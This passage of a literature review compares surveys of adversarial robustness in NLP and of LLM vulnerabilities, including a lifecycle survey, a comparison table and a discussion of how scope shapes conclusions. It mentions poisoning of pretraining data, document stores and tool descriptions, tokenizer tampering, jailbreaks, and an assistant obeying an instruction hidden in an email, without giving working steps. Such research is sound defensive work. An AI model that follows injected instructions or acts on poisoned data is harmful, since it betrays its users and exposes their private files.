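Wang, Wang and Yang's NAACL 2022 survey treats attacks as one of several ways test data can differ from training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, from 2023, covers research on attacks, unfamiliar domains and dataset biases together. Both help readers ask whether an improvement in robustness to one kind of change carries over to another, a question left out of surveys that cover only attacks.

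Surveys of large language models also cover the software around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, follow a system through eight stages: data collection, pretraining, safety training, packaging and distribution, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and maintenance. They object to earlier surveys that sort attacks by name, because one name can cover very different problems. "Poisoning", for example, can mean planting text in the pretraining data, in a company's document store or in the description of a tool, and a defence against one may do nothing against the others.

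This survey covers attacks that *Robust Natural Language Processing* leaves out, such as tampering with the tokenizer in a downloaded model. It also gives a checklist for reporting experiments. A study should state what the attacker can reach, what the defender is protecting, what counts as success and how much the defence reduces the system's usefulness.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer principles more than measurements. They write the risk of a deployed system as

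R = f(E, F, I, D, O),

where the letters stand for exposure, the feasibility of an attack, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and how well the operator can reconstruct what happened. They never specify f, so two people could agree on all five inputs and still rank two systems differently. They argue that defences rarely work well in combination and call for tests of whole combinations, but they run no such tests themselves.

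Other recent surveys each cover one part of the field. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that process other kinds of input besides text. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a paper on a defence against adversarial prompts, cites separate surveys from 2025 on backdoors, on attack and defence techniques, and on ways to improve and measure robustness.

The table compares six of the works. A dash marks a topic outside a work's stated aims.

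| Work | Stages | Defences | Certificates | Validity of altered texts | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Model design, pretraining | – | – | – | – |
| Yoo and colleagues (experiment) | Input text | – | – | Automatic limits on similarity | Success rate, queries, quality of the text |
| *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks* | Input text | – | – | Constraints, as one of four parts of an attack | – |
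| *Robust Natural Language Processing* | Input text, embeddings, bias in datasets | Two overlapping sections | Interval bounds, smoothing | Warns that success rates ignore quality | Six metrics, benchmark datasets |
| Goyal and colleagues | Input text, model training | Main subject | One section | Naturalness | Metrics, datasets, software |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Eight, from data collection to maintenance | At every stage | Notes that none exist for safety training | Judges success by the harm done | Checklist for reporting |

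The surveys cover validity least. Omar and colleagues, for instance, report that annotators assigned the original label to over 90% of the reviews altered by the genetic attack. Their account of the attack omits the much less favourable ratings that Morris and colleagues collected on how well it preserved meaning.

### How scope changes the conclusions

A reader of a survey on robustness to unfamiliar data would probably conclude that BERT is more robust than an LSTM. Omar and colleagues cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained models on one kind of data and tested them on another. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older designs, including LSTMs.

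A survey limited to attacks could reach the opposite conclusion. Pruthi and colleagues' one-letter attack left BERT less accurate than an LSTM that read whole words. Both results can be right, because pretraining on varied text prepares a model for new topics and styles but not for an attacker who searches for the most damaging misspelling. Omar and colleagues cite both papers but list the comparison between BERT and an LSTM as an open question. The question has no single answer when "robustness" covers both cases.

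Which defence looks best also depends on a survey's scope. *Robust Natural Language Processing* concludes that robust training (mainly training with interval bounds) protects models better than adversarial training or data augmentation, based on tests in which the attacker swaps words to get a wrong label. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang study systems that can send email and run commands, and they recommend limiting the system's permissions before trying to improve the model. Neither defence covers both cases, since interval training wouldn't stop an assistant from obeying an instruction hidden in an email, nor would limiting permissions stop a classifier from misreading a film review.

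The same difference affects how the surveys rank attacks. In a survey of classifiers, the attack with the highest success rate looks the most dangerous. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an injection that rarely works against an agent with access to private files can matter more than a reliable jailbreak of a chatbot without tools.

### Which survey to read

A developer who needs to protect a text classifier should start with Goyal and colleagues, then look for newer tests of any defence that seems suitable, including tests with attacks designed to defeat it. Someone building or comparing attacks will get more from *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* and the experiments of Yoo and colleagues.

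For a team connecting a language model to documents and tools, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang provide the best list of what to check before release, but the team will need another source for measured success rates. If the main worry is that users will write in a new dialect or about new topics, the 2022 and 2023 surveys that include natural changes are a better place to start.

*Robust Natural Language Processing* is most useful as an index to papers published between 2017 and 2021. Anyone who wants to quote a figure from it should look up the original paper first.
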